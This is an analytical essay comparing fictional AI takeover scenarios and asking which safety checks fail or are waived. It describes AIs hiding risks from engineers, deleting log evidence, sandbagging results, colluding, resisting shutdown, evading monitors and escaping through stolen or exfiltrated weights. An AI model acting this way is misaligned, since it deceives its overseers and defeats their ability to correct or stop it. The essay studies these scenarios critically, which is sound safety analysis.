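The most detailed variant is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026. Its author wrote it with help from Kokotajlo's team during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind. In the variant, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind at the start of 2027, and China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists when people decide to shut it down.

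The author also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important. Because five things changed at once, readers can't attribute a different ending to the closer rivals alone.

In May 2027 the companies have a new generation of AI agents, and their boards argue about whether to sell them. Some executives want to give the engineers more time to fix faults, and say that serving an expensive model to customers wastes computing power that could go into research. The executives who want to sell prevail. They argue that the first company to market will win the revenue and the investors, and that without the money they can't keep building data centres.

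Both sides of this argument are thinking about the race. These companies sell their models because they need the money to stay in it. A company that cared only about getting ahead in research would have kept its model for internal use, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update a software library used by the machines that dispense medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely needed safety check. Some weeks later, under heavy load, the machines give extra doses and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the model's logs that it had identified the risk of an overdose, went ahead, and didn't tell the engineers. According to a footnote, training had rewarded speed and never included the conditions that arose in the hospital. The author doesn't mention whether anyone at the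 hospital reviewed the new code.

The public is already angry about unemployment and suicides linked to AI, and protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2 at once. The White House puts more federal staff into oversight positions at all three companies. Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for national security evaluations. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

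One commenter on the scenario didn't believe people would react like this, arguing that the public soon forgets even terrorist attacks, that such a shift might take 10,000 deaths, and that the resulting policy would probably still be wrong. In the plot, Congress had already been debating the bill for a long time, so the deaths only had to win over the last few votes, which partly answers the objection. The speed is harder to defend, because the boardroom debates, the software update, the weeks before the deaths, the investigation and the vote in Congress all happen in May and June.

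The new law also achieves little. It gives officials access to the weights, but the author mentions no power to forbid a system's use. By the end of September, companies are using three stronger models internally, and the Department of Energy has not appeared in any of the decisions to deploy them. When the President wants someone to examine Agent-4 in October, he issues a separate executive order.

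### "No time for paranoia"

| When (2027) | Gate | Result | Support | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Release of the new agents | Waived | Argued | Revenue and investment |
| July–August | Internal deployment of Neuro-3 | Passed | Asserted | Training seems to have worked, and OpenBrain is pulling ahead |
| July–August | Internal deployment of Elara-3 | Passed | Asserted | The researchers are satisfied |
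| September | Internal deployment of Agent-4 | Absent | Asserted | None |
| October | Federal examination of Agent-4 | Held | Shown | It is more likely than not to be misaligned |
| November | Completion of tests on Elara-3 before wider use | Waived | Argued | China has taken the lead |

NeuroMorph does learn something from the deaths. Its safety team had been seeing less reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers didn't intend. The team now finds that much of the apparent decline came from the behaviour becoming subtler and harder to catch. The company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. It has particular success with deception probes, which look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and take little computing power to run.

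NeuroMorph then retrains the model, names it Neuro-3 and puts it to work on the company's own research. The retraining seems to have worked, but NeuroMorph can't rule out that the fault has only become harder to see, as had happened before. "There is no time for paranoia, though," the narrator remarks, because OpenBrain's lead is growing. NeuroMorph accepts the inconclusive result to keep up with its competitor, within about two months of the deaths its model caused.

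The story would have ended the same way if NeuroMorph had spent another month checking Neuro-3. The model never harms anyone, and in October NeuroMorph merges with Elaris, which keeps its own model as the flagship.

Elaris gives in to similar pressure. In the spring it had avoided "neuralese", a dense form of machine reasoning that people can't read, because misbehaviour would be harder to catch. By August readable reasoning is too inefficient to compete, and Elaris switches to neuralese. The new model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned, partly because of NeuroMorph's latest research on reading a model's inner workings. The outcome also reflects the author's optimism about alignment, which they say is greater than that of the rest of the AI Futures Project.

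OpenBrain hardly reacts to the deaths. According to a footnote, it is spending 3% of its computing power on safety in the summer, the same share it spends on alignment in *AI 2027*. Elaris is spending 7%. The incident makes NeuroMorph more careful, but OpenBrain is the company that builds Agent-4.

### Washington shuts Agent-4 down

Agent-4 appears in September, and in October, much as in *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo about it. This time the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other under Department of Energy supervision. For a week, isolated copies of the two systems run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise.

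Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's record. The human scientists find the results ambiguous and conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned.

Their report also warns that a misaligned model of this kind could probably protect its goals from any further training. That makes it much harder to defend the chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027*, which is to keep Agent-4 working with more training and monitoring. Officials worry that they could lose the race with China if they shut Agent-4 down, but they reason that neither country will win if it is misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy.

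The reader sees both the evidence and the alternatives, so this decision gets the grade "shown". None of the decisions in *AI 2027* got that grade.

The decision was also easier than the one in *AI 2027*. America could fall back on Elara-3, so it could give up Agent-4 and stay in the race. The author makes a similar point later, when Agent-4 predicts that countries without a good model of their own will find it harder to refuse its help. Officials in Washington also believed America was still ahead, not knowing that Chinese hackers already had a copy of Agent-4.

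### How Agent-4 gets away

Agent-4 had prepared for trouble by letting a Chinese attempt to steal models succeed and hiding the evidence. Such attempts were common, and Agent-4 did much of the work on OpenBrain's cybersecurity. If it had instead tried to copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centres, it would have had little computing power, no excuse if someone caught it, and no powerful allies.

DeepCent's staff give the stolen copy to their own model, Deep-1, and tell it to be careful. Deep-1 is misaligned too. It evades the company's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 in secret, and agrees to cooperate. After the American report, DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because it fears sabotage and partly because its own improved model, now called Deep-2, is almost as capable. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers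 around the world.

On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights on every platform it can reach. It tells foreign leaders that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. More than a dozen governments begin to use it, cautiously at first. Many of them fear being left behind by a superintelligent America, so they see the United States as the dangerous rival. As tensions rise, many countries let Agent-4 choose targets for drones and missiles.

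By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they bargain instead. They agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 will manage the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The other governments think they are signing an arms control treaty. People survive and keep the Earth, but they can no longer shut down the AIs that will own most of space.

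The escape had already happened by the time the President acted. In September, OpenBrain had let Agent-4 work on the company's own security, and nobody in the story questions that decision. A rule keeping new models away from the security systems that guard them might have achieved more than the shutdown.

In remarks published with the scenario, Kokotajlo accepts that *AI 2027* is flawed here, because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in its slowdown ending. Harms had made a similar objection. If they are right, the vote to stop Agent-4 saved humanity only because Agent-4 had not already arranged a way out.

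### Removing the causes one at a time

The author thinks that the hospital deaths and rising unemployment "wake up" society, so that the public and the government respond more forcefully when the memo leaks. Without the deaths, the country would still have had the unemployment, the anger and the leak. In *AI 2027*, a similar leak with no deaths before it was followed by a committee split 6–4. The deaths probably added to public alarm, but they may not have been necessary to cause it.

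The incident mattered more for its effect on NeuroMorph, which spent more on safety because of the four deaths. Elaris used NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which provided the case against Agent-4 and later negotiated for the Americans. Without the deaths, Elaris might have stayed with a slower model or built a less trustworthy one. Agent-4 would still have escaped, because the incident didn't change OpenBrain's security. The deaths may therefore be why people kept a quarter of space, but they don't explain the loss of the rest.

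Without NeuroMorph and Elaris, the rush to market would have been smaller, and perhaps no one would have died in the hospital. But America would also have had no second model to examine or replace Agent-4. It would have faced the situation in *AI 2027* with an Agent-4 that fights back, so in this story the domestic rivals do more good than harm.

That result depends heavily on the author's starting point. The author believes that a close race makes companies neglect safety, but gave this effect little emphasis because OpenBrain already spends only 3% on alignment in *AI 2027* and so has almost nothing left to cut. If the leader had started at 20%, the same one-month gap could have looked far more dangerous. The author also notes that having more companies raises the chance of a misaligned system as well as an aligned one, though the story happens to include an aligned one.

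China has the most influence on the ending, but not because it makes Americans hurry. Fear of China does not save Agent-4 in October. In November, when DeepCent has moved ahead, the President decides there is "no more time for deliberation" and transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris before the tests on Elara-3 are finished. This haste does no harm either, because Elara-3 turns out to be trustworthy.

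China gives Agent-4 a way to escape, with thieves to take the weights out, computing power to run them, and a misaligned AI as an ally. Without DeepCent, Agent-4 could still have copied itself onto the internet, which it regarded as a last resort, but its chances would have been much worse. In this scenario, protecting the weights from spies and from the model itself would do more good than reassuring Americans about their lead.

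### Other branches, other reactions

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), an independent writer's branch of *AI 2027*, describes thousands of small incidents. In mid-2026 someone publishes a model that can copy itself between cloud servers. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately release it to make money. By November about 100,000 copies are operating beyond anyone's control. About 70% of them are earning money, 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare, mostly with state backing, and 3% are trying to cause destruction. To remove them all, governments would have to close most of the world's data centres, which would cost too much.

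Many governments make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, and cloud companies have to check their customers' identities thoroughly. But officials designed most of these obstacles for weaker models, and Agent-2 can overcome them.

At OpenBrain the incidents have the opposite effect. The company never releases Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, but in this branch it does. After China steals the model, the American government uses it for cyberattacks, and within a month people are selling access to copies on the dark web. OpenBrain's competitors get hold of it too, which narrows the company's lead to two months. OpenBrain now gains less by keeping the model to itself and is under strong pressure to release products faster, so it releases Agent-2 in April 2027. No character defends the decision, but the logic is clear enough, since withholding the model looks pointless once criminals can buy it.

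In this variant, there are about a million rogue AIs in early 2027, and some protests draw more than 50,000 people. Yet only 8% of Americans consider AI the country's most pressing problem in April, compared with 5% at the same point in *AI 2027*. In the other variant, four deaths are enough to get a law through Congress. The two variants differ in how much harm it takes to move the public.

The incidents don't delay Agent-4 either. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, by the same author, explains that the early rogue AIs aren't clever enough to be a major concern, so most events match *AI 2027* until Agent-4 escapes in October 2027. But in the longer run, the constant crises help by keeping governments willing to cooperate. The branch ends with two power blocs sharing the solar system under a treaty that superintelligent AIs oversee.

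*Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* is a shorter and rougher branch by Shanzson, a reader of *AI 2027*, in which officials react to harm caused by AI in many different ways. It begins with coding agents that get into the files on thousands of computers and sometimes corrupt data or install malware. OpenBrain calls this an error, and regulators take little interest. Shanzson doesn't explain why, but volunteer programmers contain most of the damage, which may have made the problem easy to ignore.

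In early 2028 a household robot kills someone. The Justice Department steps in, OpenBrain has to pause development, and new laws require independent safety tests of existing and future models. The pause lasts a few months at most. By mid-2028 the President has let OpenBrain resume, and the company is hurrying to beat China. The tests play no further part in the story, and Shanzson doesn't say whether OpenBrain passed, avoided or ignored them. The race with China is the stated reason for the restart, but officials also want AI to boost the economy, so it is unclear whether the pause would have lasted without a foreign rival.

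The military has its own accident when a drone swarm kills people who were not its target. The military then restricts fully autonomous weapons, but it also classifies its work on the next generation of drones and continues in secret, so outsiders can check less than they could before the accident.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, start from a situation much like the one in *AI 2027* and describe how they would like governments to respond. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a series of "Mythos moments" persuades the American government that events are getting out of hand. (Mythos is a real line of models made by Anthropic.) But analysts insist that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. The government acts only once it can meet that objection with an agreement that lets America and China inspect each other's data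 centres.

In *AI 2040*, the foreign rival does explain why people fail to stop, since without China the Americans could have slowed down once they became frightened. The warnings matter too, because without them nobody in Washington would have looked for a deal. Without decisive action by both governments, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, ten years earlier than it does in the story. But *AI 2040* is a recommendation, so its plot is weak evidence that real warnings would lead to a deal.

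### When an incident makes things worse

A warning shot can come from a system that has little in common with a more dangerous one. Neuro-2 killed four patients by taking a shortcut, and it left a record of its reasoning for investigators to find. Agent-4 harms nobody in public until a copy of it is safely in China. A government that responded only to visible accidents would learn a lot about careless systems but very little about systems that avoid visible harm until they are secure.

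Small disasters may also leave a society less able to deal with a large one. If AI advisers mislead politicians, or automated weapons and surveillance systems fail, a government loses trust and working institutions that it will need later. Several variants include something like this. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals because it expects desperate governments to hand over more power. Some governments bring Agent-4 into their police and cyberdefence work. Crime falls sharply, and they come to depend on Agent-4, which had made the problem worse. The destructive AIs in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* attack targets that human hackers usually leave alone, such as disaster relief, and poorer countries suffer most. In Shanzson's story, a struggling AI company releases an engineered virus, and the pandemic increases demand for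 AI at least tenfold.

The response to a rogue AI can also do damage. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* summarises an older story, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, in which the authorities try to lock down the internet to stop the AI. Law-abiding companies go offline, causing a worldwide recession, but most of the networks the AI uses keep running.

Once a dangerous system is loose, it isn't obvious that caution means slowing down. That comparison leaves open whether governments would pause development until they had dealt with Agent-4, or speed it up to build an AI clever enough to catch it. In the AI Futures Project's variant, the White House is seriously considering a joint pause with China at the end of October. A few days later, with China in the lead, more than 300,000 automated researchers are working around the clock to improve Elara-3.

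## Stories in which no test is waived

In some takeover stories, nobody argues about whether to stop the AI. The danger appears during training or a routine experiment, the existing checks give no warning, and nobody has to waive a test. Two much-discussed examples are the story of Sable, which fills three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the book. They want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task.

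### Sable thinks overnight

Galvanic, a fictional AI company, has just finished training Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable differs from earlier models because it has a long-term memory like a person's, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it on hard math problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI.

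After an hour Sable's thinking has changed so much that the company's monitoring no longer reliably recognises dangerous thoughts. Sable realises that it could achieve more if it escaped. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to avoid attention. In the morning the engineers, pleased with the results, train Sable further on them. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies on the customers' networks begin to cooperate and steal Sable's weights.

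Galvanic takes precautions. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, collected passages from the book in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, Galvanic trains its models not to escape, using half a dozen methods that had all worked on earlier models. On the book's website, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AI supervisors and honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to misbehave. They didn't want readers to think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies.

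In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus nevertheless complains that the team behind Sable does "no real safety testing". Both descriptions can be true, because Galvanic had tested its safeguards on older models, but the plot includes no safety test that Sable has to pass before it gets 200,000 chips. The overnight run comes closest, but it measures how good Sable is at mathematics.

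Only Galvanic's engineers could have stopped Sable before it escaped. They could have done so before the run, on the morning after it, or before the release.

### A reply to a reviewer

The AI in Gwern's story begins as HQU, an experiment at a fictional technology giant called MoogleBook. A researcher there has a paper under review, and one reviewer wants more runs for error bars. The researcher starts a run and goes out drinking.

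An international agreement, the Taipei Entente, requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) The limit is meant to prevent a repeat of an accident with an earlier AI that probably needed more than 75,000 petaflop-days. HQU's run stays under the limit, which excludes the computing used to make the run's datasets and other ingredients. The researcher is glad, because a month's delay would make him miss the deadline for his reply.

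At three in the morning, partway through the run, HQU suddenly realizes that it is an agent in a world. Researchers had expected this only from models at least a hundred times larger than any in existence. HQU has also read about a fictional evil AI called Clippy, and it suspects that it is Clippy. It works out that seizing control of its own reward would bring it more reward than any task. Nobody is watching the logs, but Gwern adds that anyone watching would have seen only a small bump on a graph.

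The model then escapes over its live internet connection. MoogleBook allows the connection because models learn more from real websites and nothing very bad has happened so far. An alarm that should detect a model leaving the company doesn't go off, even though 50 terabytes of data are being transferred. Gwern's joking explanation is that MoogleBook's researchers "have forgotten how to count that low".

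| Story | Gate | Failure | Support | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Permission for the overnight run | Absent | Asserted | None |
| Sable | Monitoring during the run | Passed | Argued | The safeguards were designed for earlier models |
| Sable | Review the next morning | Passed | Asserted | The results please the engineers |
| Sable | Safety test or outside review before release | Absent | Asserted | None |
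| Clippy | Notice and ethics approval | Narrowed | Argued | The run is below the limit |
| Clippy | Permission to connect to the internet | Passed | Argued | Nothing very bad has happened so far |
| Clippy | Someone to watch or audit the run | Absent | Asserted | It is the middle of the night |
| Clippy | Alarm for a model leaving the company | Passed | Asserted | A joke about the staff |

The narrator explains the failure of Galvanic's monitoring at some length, so it counts as argued even though no character gives the reason.

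The two failures at the moment of Clippy's escape matter most to the plot. The change inside the model was almost impossible to see, but its departure could have been noticed. If MoogleBook had kept HQU offline, or if the alarm had worked, the story might have ended on its first day. Giving the researcher another two months for his reply would have changed nothing, because no one needs permission for a run of that size.

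At one point in Gwern's story, more checking makes things worse. A government laboratory has an AI called LevAIthan, which its builders made safe by dividing it into many weaker models whose messages people can read. This also makes it slow, and it takes most of a day to tell its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers who read the message have no authority to push buttons but can rule out a false alarm, so they run LevAIthan again and start auditing its output. Clippy destroys the machine before they finish. It is unclear whether the button would have saved anyone, since Clippy controlled about a billion devices by then, and a later attempt to shut down much of the internet fails.

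### Without the rivals

No competitor affects the safety checks in either story. Gwern's story has no rival company. In SuperSummary's plot summary, rival developers appear only months after Sable's escape, although SuperSummary connects Galvanic's decision to release Sable with competitive pressure. Even if Galvanic were the only AI company in the world, it could still run Sable overnight, like the results and sell the model.

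Competition does influence the AIs. Sable sabotages other companies' projects, finds that it can't reach some military laboratories, and turns to engineering a plague partly because a competing AI could threaten it. Without competitors, many people might have lived longer, but they would not have regained control. Clippy assumes that whoever trained it kept careful logs and is already hunting for it. Nobody is, but the assumption leads it to choose a fast takeover over a stealthy one that might have taken decades.

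Yudkowsky and Soares give rivals a larger role when they discuss the real world. If three responsible companies refuse to build a superintelligence and a fourth goes ahead, they argue, only the fourth company's caution matters. They use rivals to explain why one company's restraint wouldn't be enough, not why Galvanic's monitoring failed.

### The case against relying on tests

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers to find out what the model will do. Training for success also produces systems that pursue goals, and they expect these goals to differ from the ones the engineers intended. A capable enough AI would then see that it could get more of what it wants by taking control. In *Why is Galvanic depicted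 as being insufficiently careful?*, they stress that this incentive comes from the AI's situation, not from a bad temper that engineers could train out of it.

Kraus quotes a further problem with testing from the book's online material. An AI that can't kill its testers when a test fails is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, so safeguards that work on the weaker AI may not work on the stronger one. In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. The only full test would be to build the dangerous AI and see whether it takes over.

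Even a test that finds a problem may not help. A company might respond to warning signs with one clever fix after another until the signs stop. It would then be unable to tell whether the fixes had solved the problem or the model had become better at hiding it, much as OpenBrain was with Agent-3.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that Galvanic kept going despite warning signs, and that a sufficiently paranoid company would have seen them and shut Sable down. They call Galvanic's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story", but they also call it realistic, so they seem to mean that this is where people could most easily have broken the chain of events. The Sable story therefore contains a reckless decision, but Galvanic makes it without the debate that OpenBrain's committee had.

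The authors expect that more caution would only have delayed the disaster if Galvanic had still kept building smarter AIs. Backing off after the first few warnings would have kept Galvanic from causing the disaster, but a less careful company could still have caused it. The book briefly describes a version in which the company alerts the government and officials argue about whether other countries will build a smarter AI first. The cautious side wins the argument, but more reckless people later run a stolen copy of the company's AI.

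Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose a careless company partly because it was easier to write about. Defeating a more careful company would have taken a smarter AI, further in the future. Some safety tests and reviews may therefore be missing from the Sable story for literary reasons.

### Does the story assume what it needs to prove?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objects to the book's claim that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She thinks the claim depends on an unstated assumption that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about controlling one. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, she expects people to have more than one try. Kraus similarly can't see why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to be fatal.

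Max Harms, who also criticised *AI 2027*, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He points out that Sable can't improve itself much until people have lost control, and says the authors wrote it this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly makes itself smarter. He agrees that people can learn from weaker AIs, but compares the first AI able to take over to an asteroid heading for Earth. Earlier space missions would help, but people would still have only one chance to deflect it.

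In the comments under Harms's essay, Collier gave up some of her original wording about an intelligence explosion but kept her main objection, that Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter disagreed, saying that Sable only has more of the general problem-solving ability that already led real models to cheat on coding tests. Collier answered that if Sable's behaviour is a stronger form of something familiar, studying the familiar form should help contain the stronger one. She called the book's account of why earlier safeguards must fail "a parable, not an argument".

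Harms is right that the story doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but it does need safeguards that worked on every earlier model to fail on this one before anyone realises. The important question is whether an AI slightly too weak to take over behaves like one that is strong enough. Harms calls this a hard call. The weaker AI might have no reason to scheme, because it would gain nothing by it, or it might scheme clumsily and give researchers a useful warning. His uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a passed test, but it doesn't show that tests are bound to fail, so it doesn't support the claim in the book's title that everyone dies.

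Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar verdict in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He largely accepts that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he expects that by the time anyone can build one, researchers will have had powerful AIs around for a while and will be used to seeing them misbehave. He says the book barely discusses why this experience wouldn't help.

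AI in Context's video tells the story without some of its technical novelties. Its Sable reasons in text, as current models do, and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. AI in Context wanted to show that a dangerous scenario may not need a major breakthrough. But people can read text, so this version depends less on the danger being invisible and more on people failing to look.

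Kraus also finds the setting implausible. In the story, there is no meaningful AI regulation, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. He doubts that society would still be so unprepared by the time an AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis. The European Union and California already have laws on advanced AI, which supports his point about regulation, but it is less clear how far those laws apply to an internal experiment like Galvanic's overnight run.

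Less sympathetic critics object to using a story at all. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book offers parables and analogies instead of the evidence readers would expect, and The Spectator described the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi". In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, which the story illustrates. They would have liked to tell ten stories, or a hundred, all with the same ending. If they are right that nearly every path ends the same way, no event in the plot matters much to their case, and a reader who wants to dispute the ending has to dispute the claims about technology.

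### A reckless decision or a hidden danger

The race ending of *AI 2027* is believable only if six members of a committee would keep using an AI after hearing evidence that it was working against them. Readers can check that against how real committees behave. The stories of Sable and Clippy depend on an AI becoming dangerous without setting off any alarm. The relevant evidence for that comes from experiments on whether safeguards developed for one generation of models still work on the next, and knowing how committees behave is little help.

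Collier finds *AI 2027* more believable for this reason. She says its characters fail for "pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons", whereas the Sable story makes success look impossible. Harms thinks she exaggerates the difference, since Galvanic's engineers also have time to notice the warning signs. He believes real developers already see a "steady trickle of red flags", none alarming enough to make most developers change course.

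Harms has the better reading of the plot. Kraus points out that Sable starts thinking in a language that Galvanic's interpreters can't yet decode, and that more cautious researchers would have treated this as a warning. If Galvanic had required a run to stop when the monitors could no longer follow the model's reasoning, and somebody had noticed that they couldn't, Sable might have lasted little more than an hour. Clippy needed an internet connection and a broken alarm. Both AIs change in ways that are hard to detect, but each also depends on ordinary human mistakes.

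Yudkowsky and Soares mention one possible future in which AI spreads gradually through the economy, with no overnight breakthrough and no single model to test. AI often does things that nobody asked for, and people find workarounds. This goes mostly well until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other", when the world's AIs have become capable of pushing humans aside if they act together.

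## Gradual loss: competition without a single decision

When humans lose control of AI gradually, the decisions that matter come years earlier, and most are small ones about letting software do a job that a person used to do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by how they come about, describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. So there is no vote like OpenBrain's to examine.

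Three texts mainly describe a gradual loss of control through competition, with no single decision behind it: *What failure looks like* (2019) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) by Andrew Critch, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra writes about one company and one AI, and assumes from the start that companies race. Her story belongs here because nobody waives a test in it either.

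### How a check disappears

In the first version of Critch's story, the Production Web, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and the software can do nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the rest automate too. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other. Human banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail. The "concerned and overwhelmed" board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland and drinking water eventually run out.

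No board votes to stop supervising its company, and the boards still exist at the end of the scenario, but they no longer understand what they are supervising.

In another version, regulators do better, demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or fall behind. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This is the closest the Production Web comes to describing a waived check, since governments relax existing rules for a stated reason, though Critch doesn't show any particular government doing it.

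Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect real firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly to become uncompetitive. The law adds to the pressure, because firms that employ people must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Firms also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which presumably leaves fewer people able to check the AI systems.

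One argument is that institutions have treated people reasonably well because they needed people's work, spending, taxes and military service. In the US, workers receive about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies would be more like an oil state, with less reason to listen to its citizens, who would have to be the ones demanding stricter checks. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost their work to AI, it protects their incomes but gains power over them.

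In Christiano's story, people lose the ability to tell that something has gone wrong. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police system rewarded for reducing reported crimes can do so by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints. At first people notice such tricks and improve the measure or forbid the worst abuses. Later the systems become so complicated that people rely on AI to improve the measure, and that AI pursues some other measure. Competition comes in late, when a few states try to slow down and "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

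The second half of his story adds AI systems that seek influence and behave well while that is the best way to get it. Testers who reward good behaviour then favour the systems that are best at appearing good. Some systems fail openly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People understand the danger in general but can't tell how large it is, and preventing it is expensive, so they may not act until they get a clear warning shot. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning.

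### Who would have had to act

| Story | Gate | Failure | Support | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Human correction of what AI systems aim at | Absent | Argued | Governments together, while people could still spot a bad measure |
| Critch | Supervision by boards and regulators | Absent, or waived where countries loosen their rules | Argued | Governments together, before people depended on the companies |
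| Kulveit and colleagues | Human oversight in firms and public agencies | Waived a little at a time, with nobody checking the total | Argued | Firms, voters and governments at about the same time |
| Cotra | Safety tests | Passed | Argued | The testers, with better methods |
| Cotra | A decision to stop before the AI is too powerful | Absent | Asserted, as an open assumption | The company, and anyone else able to build such an AI |

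One careful company can't do much in the first three stories. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to redirect the whole group than to hold back one member. He calls competitive pressure a "control loop" because it keeps removing slower producers, whoever they are. He thinks making each AI system care about people would help, but that somebody would also have to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level.

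Anyone trying to stop a gradual loss of control would have to act early, while things were going well. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "the ship has sailed" once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, because nearly everyone doing anything would then be an AI that didn't want to reverse the change. Before that point, though, people would be getting richer, and educated observers would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also expect economic growth to hide the loss of influence for some time.

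The paper therefore proposes measuring the gradual loss, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. This would at least make someone responsible for checking the total, though it would not give them the power to act on it. The paper concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Reducing competition also has dangers. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns against measures that leave fewer AI providers or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few, because a world run by a small unelected group would also be a bad outcome. It favors narrow rules aimed at specific, measurable risks. That approach is poorly suited to gradual loss until someone works out how to measure it.

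### A mechanism or a premise

Competition can eliminate a safety check even when nobody wants that. Suppose two lenders use AI to approve loans, and one spends 3% of its revenue on staff who review the decisions. The other skips the review and charges less. If borrowers switch, the first lender either shrinks or dismisses its reviewers. Similarly, a government department that checks everything may lose budget and influence to one that produces results faster.

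The mechanism fails if the careless lender's mistakes cost it more than 3%, if borrowers will pay extra for reliability, or if the law requires both lenders to review. So it depends on quantities, and none of these authors supplies them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, which suggests that the cost would be high, but they don't estimate it. Critch just writes that the slower companies "begin to fall behind". (Mathematical models of races at least say how large the advantage from cutting corners has to be.)

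Critch comes close to running the removal test on his own story, the Production Web, by telling it four ways. Managers are automated first in one version and engineers in another, and in a third, banks automate to keep up. The fourth takes only a couple of years and involves software organisations that trade in a new digital currency. These organisations build free houses and give the homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. All four versions end the same way, but Critch wrote the endings, and he never removes the competition. Competition matters a lot to the plot, because without it a company would have little reason to automate faster than its board could follow.

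Competition has a smaller role in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where it mostly takes away the option of going slowly. Without it, a monopoly would still save money by replacing its workers with AI, governments would still like officials who don't take bribes or challenge orders, and lonely people would still want a companion with endless patience.

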